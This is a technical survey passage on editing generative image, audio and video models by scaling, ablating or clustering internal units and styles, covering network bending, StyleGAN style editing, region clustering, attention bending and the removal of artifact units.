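A change in a middle layer passes through many more convolutions and activation functions before it reaches the image, so the effect is no longer proportional to the size of the change. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives −3 from other units and 2 from the cluster. The sum is −1, and an activation function that multiplies negative sums by 0.2 turns this into −0.2.

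Ablating the cluster lowers the sum to −3 and the output to −0.6, a change of 0.4. Scaling the cluster by 5 raises the sum to 7, which the activation function leaves unchanged, so the output rises by 7.2 to 7. Scaling changes the cluster's contribution four times as much as ablating does, but it changes the output 18 times as much.

The later layers also apply their usual textures to whatever layout they receive. For the image series *Teratome*, Broad and colleagues applied random operations to the earliest layers of the face generator. The results have the fine detail of photographic portraits but impossible shapes, as one would expect if the edit had damaged the layout of the face but not the layers that produce skin and hair.

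### How normalisation changes the effect

Generators also differ in how much of a scaled cluster's extra strength reaches the next layer. In the Progressive GAN, pixelwise normalisation divides the values of all units at a position by their root mean square. Suppose that a cluster accounts for a share *q* of the total squared values at that position, and that a user scales it by *p* just before this step. The cluster's squared values grow by *p*², so the total changes by a factor of 1 − *q* + *p*²*q*. The normalisation divides by the square root of this factor, and the net effect is

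$$\text{cluster: } \frac{p}{\sqrt{1-q+p^2q}} \qquad \text{all other units: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-q+p^2q}}$$

If the cluster has a fifth of the total (*q* = 0.2) and the user scales it by 5, the factor is 0.8 + 25 × 0.2 = 5.8. Its square root is about 2.4, so the cluster ends up at 5/2.4 ≈ 2.1 times its original strength, and the other units fall to 1/2.4 ≈ 0.42 times theirs.

| Scaling factor *p* | Cluster, with pixelwise normalisation | Other units, with pixelwise normalisation | Cluster, in StyleGAN2 | Other units, in StyleGAN2 |
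|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 (ablation) | 0 | 1.12 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.12 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 0.42 | 5 | 1 |

This cluster can never exceed 1/√0.2, or 2.24, times its original strength, however large the scaling factor. The cancellation is only partial because the ratio between the cluster and the other units is still 5 to 1, so the balance between them changes as intended but the overall strength does not. Scaling by −1 is unaffected because it doesn't change the squared values.

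A user can also scale the cluster after the normalisation. The full change then reaches the next convolution, but another normalisation follows that convolution and again holds the overall strength constant. If a user scaled every unit in the layer by 5, and the next layer had no bias terms, the next normalisation would cancel the edit.

StyleGAN2 has no such step. Its demodulation divides the modulated weights *w*′ by a number calculated from those weights alone:

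$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

This formula does not include the feature maps, so multiplying a map by 5 leaves the divisor unchanged, and the next convolution receives five times the usual contribution from that unit. This is why Karras and colleagues describe demodulation as weaker than the normalisation it replaced.

If the user multiplied the unit's style by 5 instead, the divisor would also grow, because the style is part of *w*′. This would partly cancel the edit, as in the Progressive GAN, except that *q* would now be the cluster's share of the squared weights. Scaling the map is therefore a stronger edit than scaling its style, although the two would be equivalent without demodulation.

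The same factor can therefore produce a mild change in one generator and a severe one in another, so the effect of a factor of 5 in StyleGAN2 is weak evidence of its effect in a Progressive GAN.

### A cluster that ablation barely affects

Broad and colleagues found a cluster in layer 3 of the church generator that seemed to do almost nothing. Ablating it removed only a small roof structure behind the trees. Clusters in that layer average 102 units, a fifth of the layer. By comparison, Bau and colleagues removed more than half of the tree pixels from a different church generator's output by ablating only 20 units.

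Scaling the same cluster by 5 removed the trees and gave the church prominent gabled roofs on its left and right sides.

Broad and colleagues conclude that ablation alone cannot reveal what a group of units does, because other units can take over its function. They recommend trying many operations, since a group that barely responds to one may respond strongly to another. They also argue that earlier methods were unlikely to give a full account of the network because they examined only individual units.

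The example shows that a cluster can have influence even when ablating it has little effect. Redundancy is one possible explanation, but not the only one. In the calculation with the activation function above, ablation had little effect even though no other unit compensated, because the next unit's sum was already negative.

Ablation may also have revealed the cluster's function, though less clearly than scaling did. Ablation removed only part of a roof, and the most visible addition after scaling was more roof. Both results would make sense if the cluster contributes to roofs. The trees may have vanished because the enlarged building took their place, and Broad and colleagues write that the gables "take precedence in the generative process".

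Scaling by a factor as large as 5 may also produce feature maps unlike any the later layers received during training, so their response may not reflect what the cluster does in ordinary images. Karras and colleagues note that StyleGAN2's styles can amplify a map tenfold or more, but that the network has to counteract this amplification for the later layers to process the data meaningfully. Scaling the map directly bypasses that correction.

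Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Raise the factor gradually from 1 to 5. If the trees fade and the gables grow steadily from the beginning, the effect is more likely to reflect the cluster's normal function than if everything changes suddenly at 4.
- Record the cluster's values in several thousand churches, and check how often they naturally reach the level that scaling by 5 produces.
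- Scale random groups of the same size by 5. If many of them also remove the trees, the result is not specific to this cluster.

The criticism of earlier methods is too broad as well. Bau and colleagues ablated sets of units, not just single ones, and also inserted units at values those units normally take. Like scaling up, insertion can reveal units whose absence goes unnoticed, and it is less likely to push their values outside the normal range.

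### Selected images

All of this evidence is selected images. Broad and colleagues do not report how many faces or churches they tried, or how often each edit had the described effect. They acknowledge that they would need to build an interface and run user studies to show more conclusively that the method balances predictable control with surprising results.

Selection is part of their artistic work. To make cover art for five singles by the band 0171, they found the generator's closest reproduction of a photograph of one member, applied random operations and generated large batches of variations. They picked out the best, and the band chose five of those. A method that produces one striking image in fifty is good enough for a record cover, but showing that a cluster controls the eyes requires measuring how often manipulating it has that effect.

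Aldegheri, Rogalska and colleagues (2023), in *Hacking Generative Models with Differentiable Network Bending*, avoid this problem by showing the first 16 outputs for each of several settings, without selection. They replace the fixed operation with a small network of two convolutions, inserted into a GAN that generates images of butterflies. This small network has about 74,000 weights when inserted at the layer with 64 units. They train only these weights, for 1,000 steps, to make the images match a text description, as measured by CLIP, a separate network that compares images with text. Training takes about three minutes on a consumer graphics card.

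The outputs combine the outline of a butterfly with the colours and textures of the description. Control over layout is poor, even when the inserted network receives the coordinates of each cell. The description "French flag" did not produce three vertical stripes. The method also lacks one advantage of network bending, because a trained mixture of all 64 units does not show what any of them does.

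### The same operations in sound

Broad and colleagues also transformed clusters in their audio model, the variational autoencoder trained on spectrograms. Ablating a cluster in its first layer removed the transients from a reconstructed recording, while scaling the same cluster by a factor of 2 made them stronger. In the third layer, eroding a cluster weakened the low and middle frequencies, and dilating it strengthened them.

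These pairs of opposite edits are better evidence of a cluster's function than a single edit, because the same property both decreases and increases. The factor of 2 is also a much smaller change from normal than the factor of 5 in the church. However, the pairs come from one recording.

The sound model includes an encoder, so a user can feed in an existing recording and alter its reconstruction, whereas a GAN starts from random numbers. Broad and colleagues report that erosion, dilation and the numerical operations still work on sound, but rotation and resizing do not transfer meaningfully. Rotating a spectrogram, for example, would turn a steady note into a glide.

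To get varied outputs, they applied operations to random units instead of clusters. In one example with a drum recording, they eroded 25% of the units in layer 1, dilated 25% in layer 2, thresholded all of layer 3 and scaled 25% of layer 4 by 1.5. Each new random selection gave another version of the same drum pattern.

### Image diffusion models

A GAN computes each feature map once per image, while a diffusion model runs the same network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. In Stable Diffusion, this network is a *UNet*, which shrinks the image data through a series of convolutions and then enlarges it.

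In *Explainability-in-Action*, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025) built a tool that inserts operations into a chosen layer of the UNet, where they take effect at every subsequent denoising step. The UNet computes new feature maps at each step, so scaling by 2 over 20 steps does not compound to a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>. But each step starts from a picture that earlier edits have altered, so small changes can build up, and later steps can also correct them. This makes the effect of one edit harder to trace than in a GAN.

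The tool also works on other parts of the system, including the text embedding (the list of numbers that represents the user's prompt). The project page, Metacreation Lab's *Model Bending (ComfyUI)*, also demonstrates adding a constant between −10 and 30 to a middle layer of the model SDXL-Turbo. Unlike scaling, adding a constant also changes cells where a unit is inactive.

Abuzuraiq and Pasquier let the user pick a layer from a diagram of the network, apply an operation and learn from experience what it tends to do. They give examples, such as a portrait with a rotation applied in different layers, but no measurements. Their work shows that the operations can change a diffusion model's images. They do not look for semantic units, so they leave open whether particular groups of units in the UNet correspond to eyes or trees.

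### Video diffusion transformers

Newer video models use a *transformer* instead of a UNet and treat a video as a long list of small patches. They have no convolutional units to scale, so *AttentionBender* (Cole and Grierson, 2026) applies network bending to cross-attention, which connects the patches with the words of the prompt. For each patch, cross-attention calculates weights that add up to 1 and determine how strongly each word influences that patch. The weights for "horse" across all the patches form a map with high values where the horse will appear.

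Each edit takes four steps:

1. Arrange the flat list of weights for each word into a grid of frames, rows and columns.
2. Apply an operation, such as resizing, rotation or blurring, to the grid of each frame.
3. Rescale the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Turn the grid back into a list and continue the normal calculation.

The third step has a similar effect to pixelwise normalisation. Suppose a patch has weights of 0.5 for "horse", 0.3 for "grass" and 0.2 for the remaining words. Doubling only the first gives 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.67, 0.2 and 0.13. The weight for "horse" therefore grows by a third instead of doubling. Doubling all three would have no effect.

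Cole and Grierson tested the method far more systematically than the earlier work did. They generated 4,560 videos with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, an open video model, using five prompts, three random starting points for each prompt, and nine operations at various strengths. They compared these videos with unedited versions by eye.

Precise edits to objects mostly failed. Enlarging the maps by 4% made a ship slightly larger, but stronger enlargement distorted it. Moving the maps moved the subject in the same direction but often broke it apart. Turning the maps upside down put recognisable parts of a horse in odd places instead of inverting the whole animal, and the sky stayed above the ground. Cole and Grierson suggest that cross-attention determines roughly where things go, while other parts of the network determine what they look like.

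Texture was easier to control. Sharpening the maps added detail, and blurring them made surfaces smoother without making the video look out of focus. Amplifying them strengthened texture and contrast, while weakening them reduced surface detail. Amplifying them by a factor of 2 sometimes also made the movement faster or more erratic.

Restricting the edit usually weakened it. Changing the map of a single word often had little visible effect, even for the main noun in the prompt. Edits in the first three of the ten denoising steps changed the layout more than edits in the last three. Edits confined to one part of the network had less effect than edits to all 30 layers. Redundancy is a plausible reason, as it is in GANs. A word's meaning may already have spread to other parts of the network, so altering one map removes only some of its influence.

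*Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2026) extends the tool to the rest of the transformer and runs at about 15 frames per second, fast enough to use while the video is playing. In one example, varying the strength of the words "purple tulip" between 0 and 1 changed the flower's colour but not the composition. This seems to conflict with the weak effect of single words in the earlier tests, but the model, operation and number of words were different, and the tulip is a selected example.

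In the real-time version, the model saves time by reusing calculations stored from earlier frames. When a user changes a setting in the middle of a video, these stored calculations can weaken or override the edit. The user can clear them or turn off storage, but the video then stays coherent for a shorter time.

The hidden neurons of the feed-forward network are this tool's closest equivalent to GAN units. This network is a part of each layer that processes every patch separately, and it has about 9,000 hidden neurons per layer. Cole and colleagues scaled different ranges of these neurons by 3 in the first ten layers, and scaling each range changed the video's structure differently. They say the results hint at what these regions do, and they plan user studies and quantitative tests.

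The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two of them together with their weights would leave the network's output unchanged. There is no particular reason to expect neighbouring neurons to share a function, so a range of a thousand is closer to a random selection than to the eye cluster in the face generator. The direct equivalent of network bending would be to group these neurons by their activity or contribution before scaling them.

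## Clustering image regions and scaling the channels behind them

Clustering can group positions in the image instead of units. The groups are then regions, such as the eyes, the hair or a bed, and the next step is to find the units that matter most in a chosen region. Both kinds of clustering start from the same numbers, which the table shows for four units of one layer at six positions in a face. Each unit's values average 0 and their squares average 1, apart from rounding.

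| Position | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Right eye | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Upper lip | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Lower lip | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Hair, left | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Hair, right | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

Clustering units means comparing columns. Units A and B have the same pattern, so they form a group, while C and D each remain alone. Clustering positions means comparing rows. The two eyes have the same four values, as do the two lips and the two patches of hair, which gives three regions. Network bending clusters the columns, after reducing each to 10 numbers.

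### From rows to regions

In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) clustered positions in the original StyleGAN. They generated 200 images and recorded a list of all the units' values at each position in a layer. A 32×32 layer has 1,024 positions, so 200 images give 204,800 lists. The lists contain no coordinates, so clustering can group both eyes into one region even though they are apart.

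The algorithm is spherical k-means, which assigns each list **a** to the cluster centre **v**<sub>k</sub> with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v}_k) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}_k}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_k\rVert}$$

This compares the proportions between the values and ignores their overall strength. If every unit is twice as strong at one position as at another, the two positions count as identical.

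Collins and colleagues tried several layers and numbers of clusters and chose the combination whose regions looked most meaningful. For both faces and bedrooms, they chose the first 32×32 layer. The regions included the eyes, nose and mouth in faces, and the bed, pillows and windows in bedrooms. A person then looked at five to ten images, named the clusters, and merged those that covered the same part. The method needs a few minutes of human judgement for each generator, but no segmentation model.

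The clustering needs to be done only once. *Segmentation in Style* (2021) reports that assigning each position in a new StyleGAN2 image to the nearest existing cluster divides the image into the same regions.

### Scoring each unit for each region

To find out which units matter in a region, Collins and colleagues calculate a score for every region *k* and unit *c*:

$$M_{k,c} = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} A_{n,c,h,w}^2\; U_{n,k,h,w}$$

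*A* is the unit's value at row *h* and column *w* of image *n*. *U* is 1 if that position belongs to the region and 0 otherwise. *N* is the number of images, and *H* and *W* are the height and width of the feature map. In the table, unit A scores 0.67 for the eyes and 0.17 each for the lips and the hair.

Unit D scores 0.67 for the hair, even though its values there are its lowest. Squaring is appropriate because the edit multiplies the feature map. Doubling −1.4 changes it by as much as doubling 1.4, so a unit can strongly affect a region where its values are far below average.

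Because the squares average 1, each unit's scores add up to 1 over all regions. Each score is therefore the share of the unit's squared activity that falls in that region, so larger regions tend to score higher. A unit that is equally active everywhere would score 0.30 for hair that covers 30% of the picture and 0.02 for eyes that cover 2%.

The regions come from one layer, but Collins and colleagues resize them to fit the other layers, so one clustering provides scores for the whole generator.

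### Copying a part from another image

Both versions of StyleGAN multiply each feature map by a style, which differs from image to image. Collins and colleagues use this to copy the appearance of one part, such as the mouth, from a reference image to a target image. For each unit, they move the target's style towards the reference's style:

$$\sigma^{\text{new}}_c = \sigma^{\text{target}}_c + q_c\,(\sigma^{\text{ref}}_c - \sigma^{\text{target}}_c)$$

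If a unit has a style of 1 in the target and 3 in the reference, *q* = 0 leaves it at 1, *q* = 0.5 gives 2 and *q* = 1 gives 3. Setting *q* to 1 for every unit would copy the whole reference image. A local edit needs a high *q* for units that matter in the chosen region and a low *q* for the rest.

A simple rule is *q<sub>c</sub>* = min(1, λ*M<sub>k,c</sub>*), which changes all units at once in proportion to their scores, with λ as the overall strength. Collins and colleagues got better results by changing the units one after another. In effect, this procedure solves

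$$\max_q \sum_c q_c\bigl[M_{k,c} - \rho(1-M_{k,c})\bigr] \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_c q_c(1-M_{k,c}) \le \varepsilon, \quad 0 \le q_c \le 1$$

They print this as a minimum, but the steps they describe maximise it:

1. Discard every unit with a score of 0.1 or less. This cut-off is *ρ*/(1 + *ρ*).
2. Sort the remaining units by score.
3. Set *q* to 1 for the unit with the highest score, then for the next, and so on.
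4. Stop when the total activity of the changed units outside the region reaches the budget *ε*.

A unit with a score of 0.8 takes 0.2 from the budget, so a budget of 20 allows 100 such units. A unit with a score of 0.2 takes 0.8, so the same budget allows only 25. Collins and colleagues tuned the budget between 20 and 100, mostly according to the target image and the part.

#### How local the edits are

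To measure locality, they compared 50,000 generated faces before and after each edit, using the squared colour difference at each pixel. Edits to the eyes and mouth stayed mostly within those parts, while edits to the nose also slightly changed the rest of the face. In both faces and bedrooms, changing units one after another caused less change outside the target region than changing them all at once, for the same amount of change inside it.

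The two images do not need to line up, because a style contains no positions. In one example, a bed takes on the appearance of another bed seen from a very different angle. The edit can also alter other parts of the image, as when editing a bed changed a picture on the wall. Some edited windows did not closely resemble the reference window.

Editing raised the FID from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms, so the edited images were somewhat further from real photographs. Copying feature-map values directly from one face to another also gave an FID of 5.4, but the examples had visibly misaligned noses, so the equal scores are poor evidence that the two methods produce equally realistic faces.

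#### Whether the same units matter in every image

Collins and colleagues average the scores over many images, which assumes that the same units control a feature such as hair in every face. *Retrieve in Style* (Chong, Chu and colleagues, 2021) tested this by calculating hair scores for each face separately and clustering the faces by those scores. Faces in the same cluster had similar hairstyles, and each cluster had its own set of high-scoring units. An average over all faces can therefore give a low score to a unit that is important for one hairstyle.

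They instead calculate each unit's scores from only the target and the reference, and keep the higher score. This makes hair transfer possible and removes the need to tune the budget for each image.

Chong and colleagues also used the scores to search a collection for faces with a similar feature. According to a classifier, the mouths matched on 81.1% of attributes, compared with 75.8% with averaged scores. The differences for eyes, nose and hair were below one percentage point. The comparison may understate how well averaged scores work, because they were tested with a single fixed setting. Image quality did not improve on the earlier method. A version of FID that corrects for the number of images, where lower is better, was 2.44 without edits, 3.47 with the earlier method and 3.73 with theirs. They attribute the difference to combinations that are rare in the training photographs, such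 as a bearded man with long hair.

### Regions that k-means misses

K-means assumes that the members of a cluster lie close to a common average. *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2022) showed that this assumption does not hold well for GANs. They used a segmentation model to label generated faces and averaged the unit values for each label. They then labelled new faces by giving each position the label of the nearest average. For StyleGAN2, the mean IoU with the segmentation model's labels was only 49.6%, even though the averages came from correctly labelled regions.

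A linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the unit values for each label and compares the sums, reached 82.7% on the same task. *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) had already found that this kind of calculation can recover the labels from the feature maps. Flat boundaries can evidently separate regions in the space of unit values even when the regions have complicated shapes.

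The method of Xu and colleagues, called KLiSH, searches for groups that such boundaries can separate. It uses no labels:

1. Run k-means with many clusters, so that most of them lie within one real region.
2. For each cluster, train a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to separate its positions from all others.
3. Discard clusters with an unusually low IoU between the classifier's prediction and the cluster, such as one that covers parts of the ear, hair and face. Run k-means again from the remaining centres.
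4. Train the classifiers again and find the cluster with the lowest IoU, which is the hardest to separate.
5. Merge it with the cluster that its classifier's results resemble most.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and let a person choose the number of clusters to keep.

For step 5, the method turns each classifier's raw score *s* into a confidence *s*<sup>†</sup> between 0 and 1 and compares two clusters *p* and *q* by cosine similarity over all positions:

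$$s^{\dagger} = \operatorname{clamp}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{s+1}{2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{ECoS}_{p,q} = \cos(\mathbf{s}^{\dagger}_p, \mathbf{s}^{\dagger}_q)$$

The clamp replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Suppose the confidences at four positions are (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0) for one piece of hair and (0.5, 0.6, 0, 0) for another. The two pieces have a similarity of 0.98. A nose cluster with confidences (0, 0, 0.2, 0.9) has a similarity of only 0.03 to the first piece, so the two pieces of hair merge.

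The table shows the mean IoU on three face generators with 20 clusters. Before calculating it, Xu and colleagues matched each cluster to the label that gave the best total.

| Method | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN | Progressive GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 50.2% | 30.9% | 15.2% |
| Approximate spectral clustering | 40.3% | 36.8% | 16.9% |
| Hierarchical clustering, better of two versions | 46.4% | 30.5% | 19.1% |
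| KLiSH | 52.7% | 41.5% | 23.1% |
| Linear classifier trained with labels | 82.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

KLiSH scores highest among the methods that use no labels on all three generators, but on StyleGAN2 it beats k-means by only 2.5 points. Each clustering score is the best of five runs, so a typical run may be worse. Xu and colleagues also report results for 26 and 30 clusters, but on two generators the k-means scores for 26 and 30 are identical, possibly because of a copying error, so the results for 20 clusters are a safer comparison.

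They also trained a segmentation model on generated faces and their KLiSH regions, then tested it on real photographs. Its mean IoU was 47.2%, about the same as a linear method achieved with one labelled image (47.1%) but below the 58.5% that method reached with ten. IoU varied widely by part, from 82.2% for skin and 76.0% for noses to zero for hats and earrings, so small or rare parts can still need labels.

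KLiSH finds regions but does not edit units. Its classifiers have one weight per unit for each region, which could provide a rough ranking of the units. However, a unit with a large weight helps to recognise the region but may not help to produce it.

### Changing one style in StyleGAN2

A user can also change a single unit by changing its style. In StyleGAN2, before demodulation, a convolution calculates each value of output map *j* as

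$$y_j = \sum_{i,k}(s_i\,w_{ijk})\,F_{ik} = \sum_{i,k}w_{ijk}\,(s_i\,F_{ik})$$

*F<sub>ik</sub>* is the value of feature map *i* at position *k* of the 3×3 window. If the style is 3, the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, then (3 × 0.5) × 4 and 0.5 × (3 × 4) both equal 6. So multiplying a unit's style by 5 is the same as multiplying its feature map by 5 before the convolution.

Demodulation partly cancels a change to a style, but the cancellation is small when only one unit's style changes. If 512 units have equal shares of the squared weights, multiplying one style by 5 increases the divisor by only about 2%.

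The colour output at each resolution has its own styles. If a feature map goes to both the colour output and the next convolution, scaling the map itself affects both, while changing one style affects only one of them.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied all 9,088 styles of a StyleGAN2 face generator, of which 6,048 scale feature maps before a convolution and 3,040 belong to the colour outputs. The figure of 6,048 is higher than the 5,056 units in network bending mainly because it includes the fixed starting grid and the 4×4 layer.

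They compared the styles with the latent vector and the mapping network's output on two measures, each ranging from 0 to 1. *Disentanglement* measures whether each number relates to at most one attribute, such as smiling or grey hair. *Completeness* measures whether each attribute relates to at most one number.

| Numbers tested | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.31 | 0.21 |
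| Mapping network's output | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Styles | 0.75 | 0.87 |

These scores come from predicting 31 attributes from the numbers, so they measure association, not control.

### Finding the styles that control a region

To find styles with a local effect, Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 images and calculated how strongly each part of each image would respond to a small change in each style. This method compares labelled regions with a unit's effect on the image, whereas dissection compares them with the unit's activity.

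For each style *u* and region *c*, they marked the places with the strongest response, choosing the threshold so that the marked area was as large as the region. They then calculated

$$\mathrm{OC}_{u,c} = \frac{|\text{marked area} \cap \text{region}|}{|\text{region}|^2}$$

Dividing the overlap by the square of the region's size favours small parts. If 8 of 10 mouth cells overlap, the score is 8/100 = 0.08, while if 80 of 100 hair cells overlap, it is 80/10,000 = 0.008. The correction may be too strong in some images, because an overlap of only 2 mouth cells would score 0.02, which is still higher than the hair's score.

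A style counted as local if the same region scored highest in most images and did so at least twice as often as any other region.

| Generator | Styles that scale feature maps | Local styles | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | clothes 34.9%, hair 21% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | windows 33.1%, wheels 27.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | bed 27.6% |

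Most of the local styles were in the middle layers. The researchers looked at the ten most local styles for each part of a face and judged that four to ten of them controlled something meaningful. Separate styles changed the ear's visibility, its shape and whether it had an earring. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) extends this work with a tool that retrieves groups of styles for a region the user marks.

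None of the 3,040 colour styles was local. When Wu and colleagues changed them at random, the colours changed but the shapes did not. Changes at coarse resolutions mainly affected the centre of the face or car, while changes at the finest resolutions had the strongest effect on the whole picture. Someone who wants to change only an image's overall colour could therefore start with the fine-resolution colour styles.

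### Finding the styles that control an attribute

A region can have many attributes, so knowing that a style affects hair does not show whether it controls colour or length. Wu and colleagues look for styles that are unusual in the same way in every image with the attribute. They measure how far each example's style is from the average over all generated images, in standard deviations. The relevance of style *u* is the average *μ* of these differences, without its sign, divided by their spread *σ*:

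$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

Suppose three grey-haired people have differences of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 for one style, and −1, 3 and 4 for another. Both average 2, but the relevance is about 12 for the first style and 0.9 for the second, because only the first is consistently unusual.

They tested the method on 26 facial attributes, with 1,000 examples of each, and checked the 30 highest-ranked styles by eye. For 16 attributes, at least one style controlled the attribute without obvious side effects, and the highest-ranked style did so for 14 of them. Grey hair had one such style, while fringes had several, each for a different hairstyle.

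Far fewer examples are often enough. With 20 examples of sideburns, smiles or grey hair, the five highest-ranked styles included a correct one more than 92% of the time when the search covered only styles local to the relevant part of the face.

The method found no single style for the other ten attributes. Some of these attributes combine changes that have separate styles. Looking young, for example, depends on wrinkles, hair colour and glasses. In other cases, the ranking by examples missed a style that exists. Wu and colleagues found styles for bushy and arched eyebrows with the region method.

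The relevance score is still in use. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) applies it to a generator of monkey faces. For each movement, such as opening the mouth, it averages the relevance over expressions with and without that movement and selects the top five styles.

### Side effects and incomplete changes

To measure side effects, Wu and colleagues use classifiers that each produce a score *l* for one attribute. They edit images until the target attribute's score has changed by a set amount, then measure the changes in the others:

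$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here *k* is the number of other attributes and *σ*(*l<sub>i</sub>*) is the usual spread of each one's score. This *attribute dependency* was lower for single styles than for two earlier methods that change many styles at once. The comparison covered only gender, grey hair and lipstick, each of which has a suitable single style.

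Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, compared editing single styles with their own method and with InterFaceGAN, which changes the mapping network's output. Each method edited 3,000 images per attribute. Success means the attribute changed by the required amount and the image still looked realistic. Purity is the share of the squared pixel change that falls inside the intended region.

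| Method | Success: fringe | Success: bushy eyebrows | Success: black hair | Purity: fringe | Purity: bushy eyebrows | Purity: black hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 95% | 96% | 93% | 69% | 5% | 52% |
| Single style | 78% | 84% | 58% | 77% | 31% | 78% |
| Wang and colleagues | 97% | 93% | 84% | 91% | 58% | 86% |

Single styles were more precise than InterFaceGAN but failed more often. Even with a single style, 69% of the change for bushy eyebrows was outside the eyebrows. A style whose strongest response is in one region can therefore still have many weaker effects elsewhere.

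Wang and colleagues explain the failures by where the unit is active. Changing the styles of a layer by Δ*s<sub>i</sub>* changes its output map *k* roughly in proportion to

$$\sum_i \Delta s_i\,(W_{k,i} \star F_i)$$

where ⋆ is the convolution. If a unit is active on only part of the chin, a stronger style makes that part of a goatee darker but cannot complete the beard. Their solution is to change the feature maps as well. They search for styles in the preceding layer that make the relevant units active throughout the region and inactive elsewhere, and mix these with the original styles, usually in equal parts. They then change the styles of those units as before.

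Using more styles can also help, but it requires balancing them. In *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023), the 200 styles with the most influence on the mouth accounted for 40.6% of the total influence of all 9,088 styles. On average, each was about 30 times as influential as one of the others. Changing several together sometimes distorted the image severely, and the paper describes balancing them as an open problem.

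*Generative Fields* (2025) found that pose and expression edits relied mainly on the same few styles. This supports the idea that a few styles can have a large effect, and suggests that some are not specific to one attribute. The two kinds of edit could still change the shared styles in different directions or by different amounts.

### What styles add to direct scaling

Styles make it easier to choose a reasonable strength because each style is a single number per image. A user can measure its normal range over a few thousand images and stay within it.

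Users often add a fixed amount to a style instead of multiplying it, so the same edit can scale a unit by different factors in different images. For example, adding 1 triples a style of 0.5 but multiplies a style of 2 by only 1.5.

Editing a photograph also requires finding styles that reproduce it. Wu and colleagues found that adjusting all the styles freely gave the closest reproduction but the least natural edits, because the resulting combinations were unlike any the generator normally produces. They got better results by training an encoder to estimate the styles and then making only 50 small corrections.

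The main limitation is that a style multiplies the whole feature map by one number. If a unit is active at both eyes, changing its style cannot edit only the left eye. Like any scaling, changing a style also cannot replace insertion or the ablation of a unit in a chosen area.

Editing one place therefore requires changing the feature maps. *Perceptually Validated Precise Local Editing for Facial Action Units with StyleGAN* (2021) finds facial regions with the clustering method of Collins and colleagues and then combines feature maps from two versions of a face. *CoralStyleCLIP* (2023) learns a mask for every layer along with the edit, so that a text request for a mohawk changes the hair but not the rest of the portrait.

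## Removing unwanted objects, watermarks and artifacts

Generators produce faults such as stains on walls, distorted faces and imitations of the watermarks in their training photographs. Training a better generator or cleaning up the photographs is expensive. But if a small set of units causes a fault, ablating those units removes it from future images too, without retraining.

The hard part of removing *artifacts*, or visible faults, is finding the units that cause them. Dissection cannot match units to most artifacts because segmentation models have labels for beds and windows but not for stains. Instead, people have to point out the faults, or an algorithm has to recognise them from the feature maps.

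### Picking out artifact units by hand

Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 images with a Progressive GAN. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, they looked at the ten images where the unit was most active. If those images had noticeable faults, they marked the unit as an artifact unit. They found 20 artifact units in about ten minutes.

They ablated all 20 and compared 10,000 generated images with 50,000 real ones. Online workers also judged 1,000 edited images against the originals.

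| Edit | FID | Workers who found the edited image more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Ablating random units had no measurable effect, so the improvement came from the choice of units. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau and colleagues report different figures, without explanation, for what appears to be the same test. There, the FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11 with the chosen units and to 52.27 with random units, and the workers' preferences were 79.0% and 50.8%, respectively. The relative improvement in FID is similar in both versions, at 39% in this one and 37% in the other.

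Bau and colleagues selected the 10,000 images in which the artifact units were highly active, since these were the most likely to be faulty. The test therefore measures how well ablation repairs bad images, and the improvement across all images is probably smaller. They report that the fault-free parts of the images stayed the same, but they did not measure this separately.

They also tried to find artifact units automatically by computing a separate FID for each unit. From 200,000 generated images, they took the 10,000 where the unit was most active and compared these with the real photographs. Most units scored well, but a few scored much worse. Of the 20 worst units, 10 were also on the hand-picked list. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one unit on average, so the score is informative, but it doesn't fully replace looking at the images.

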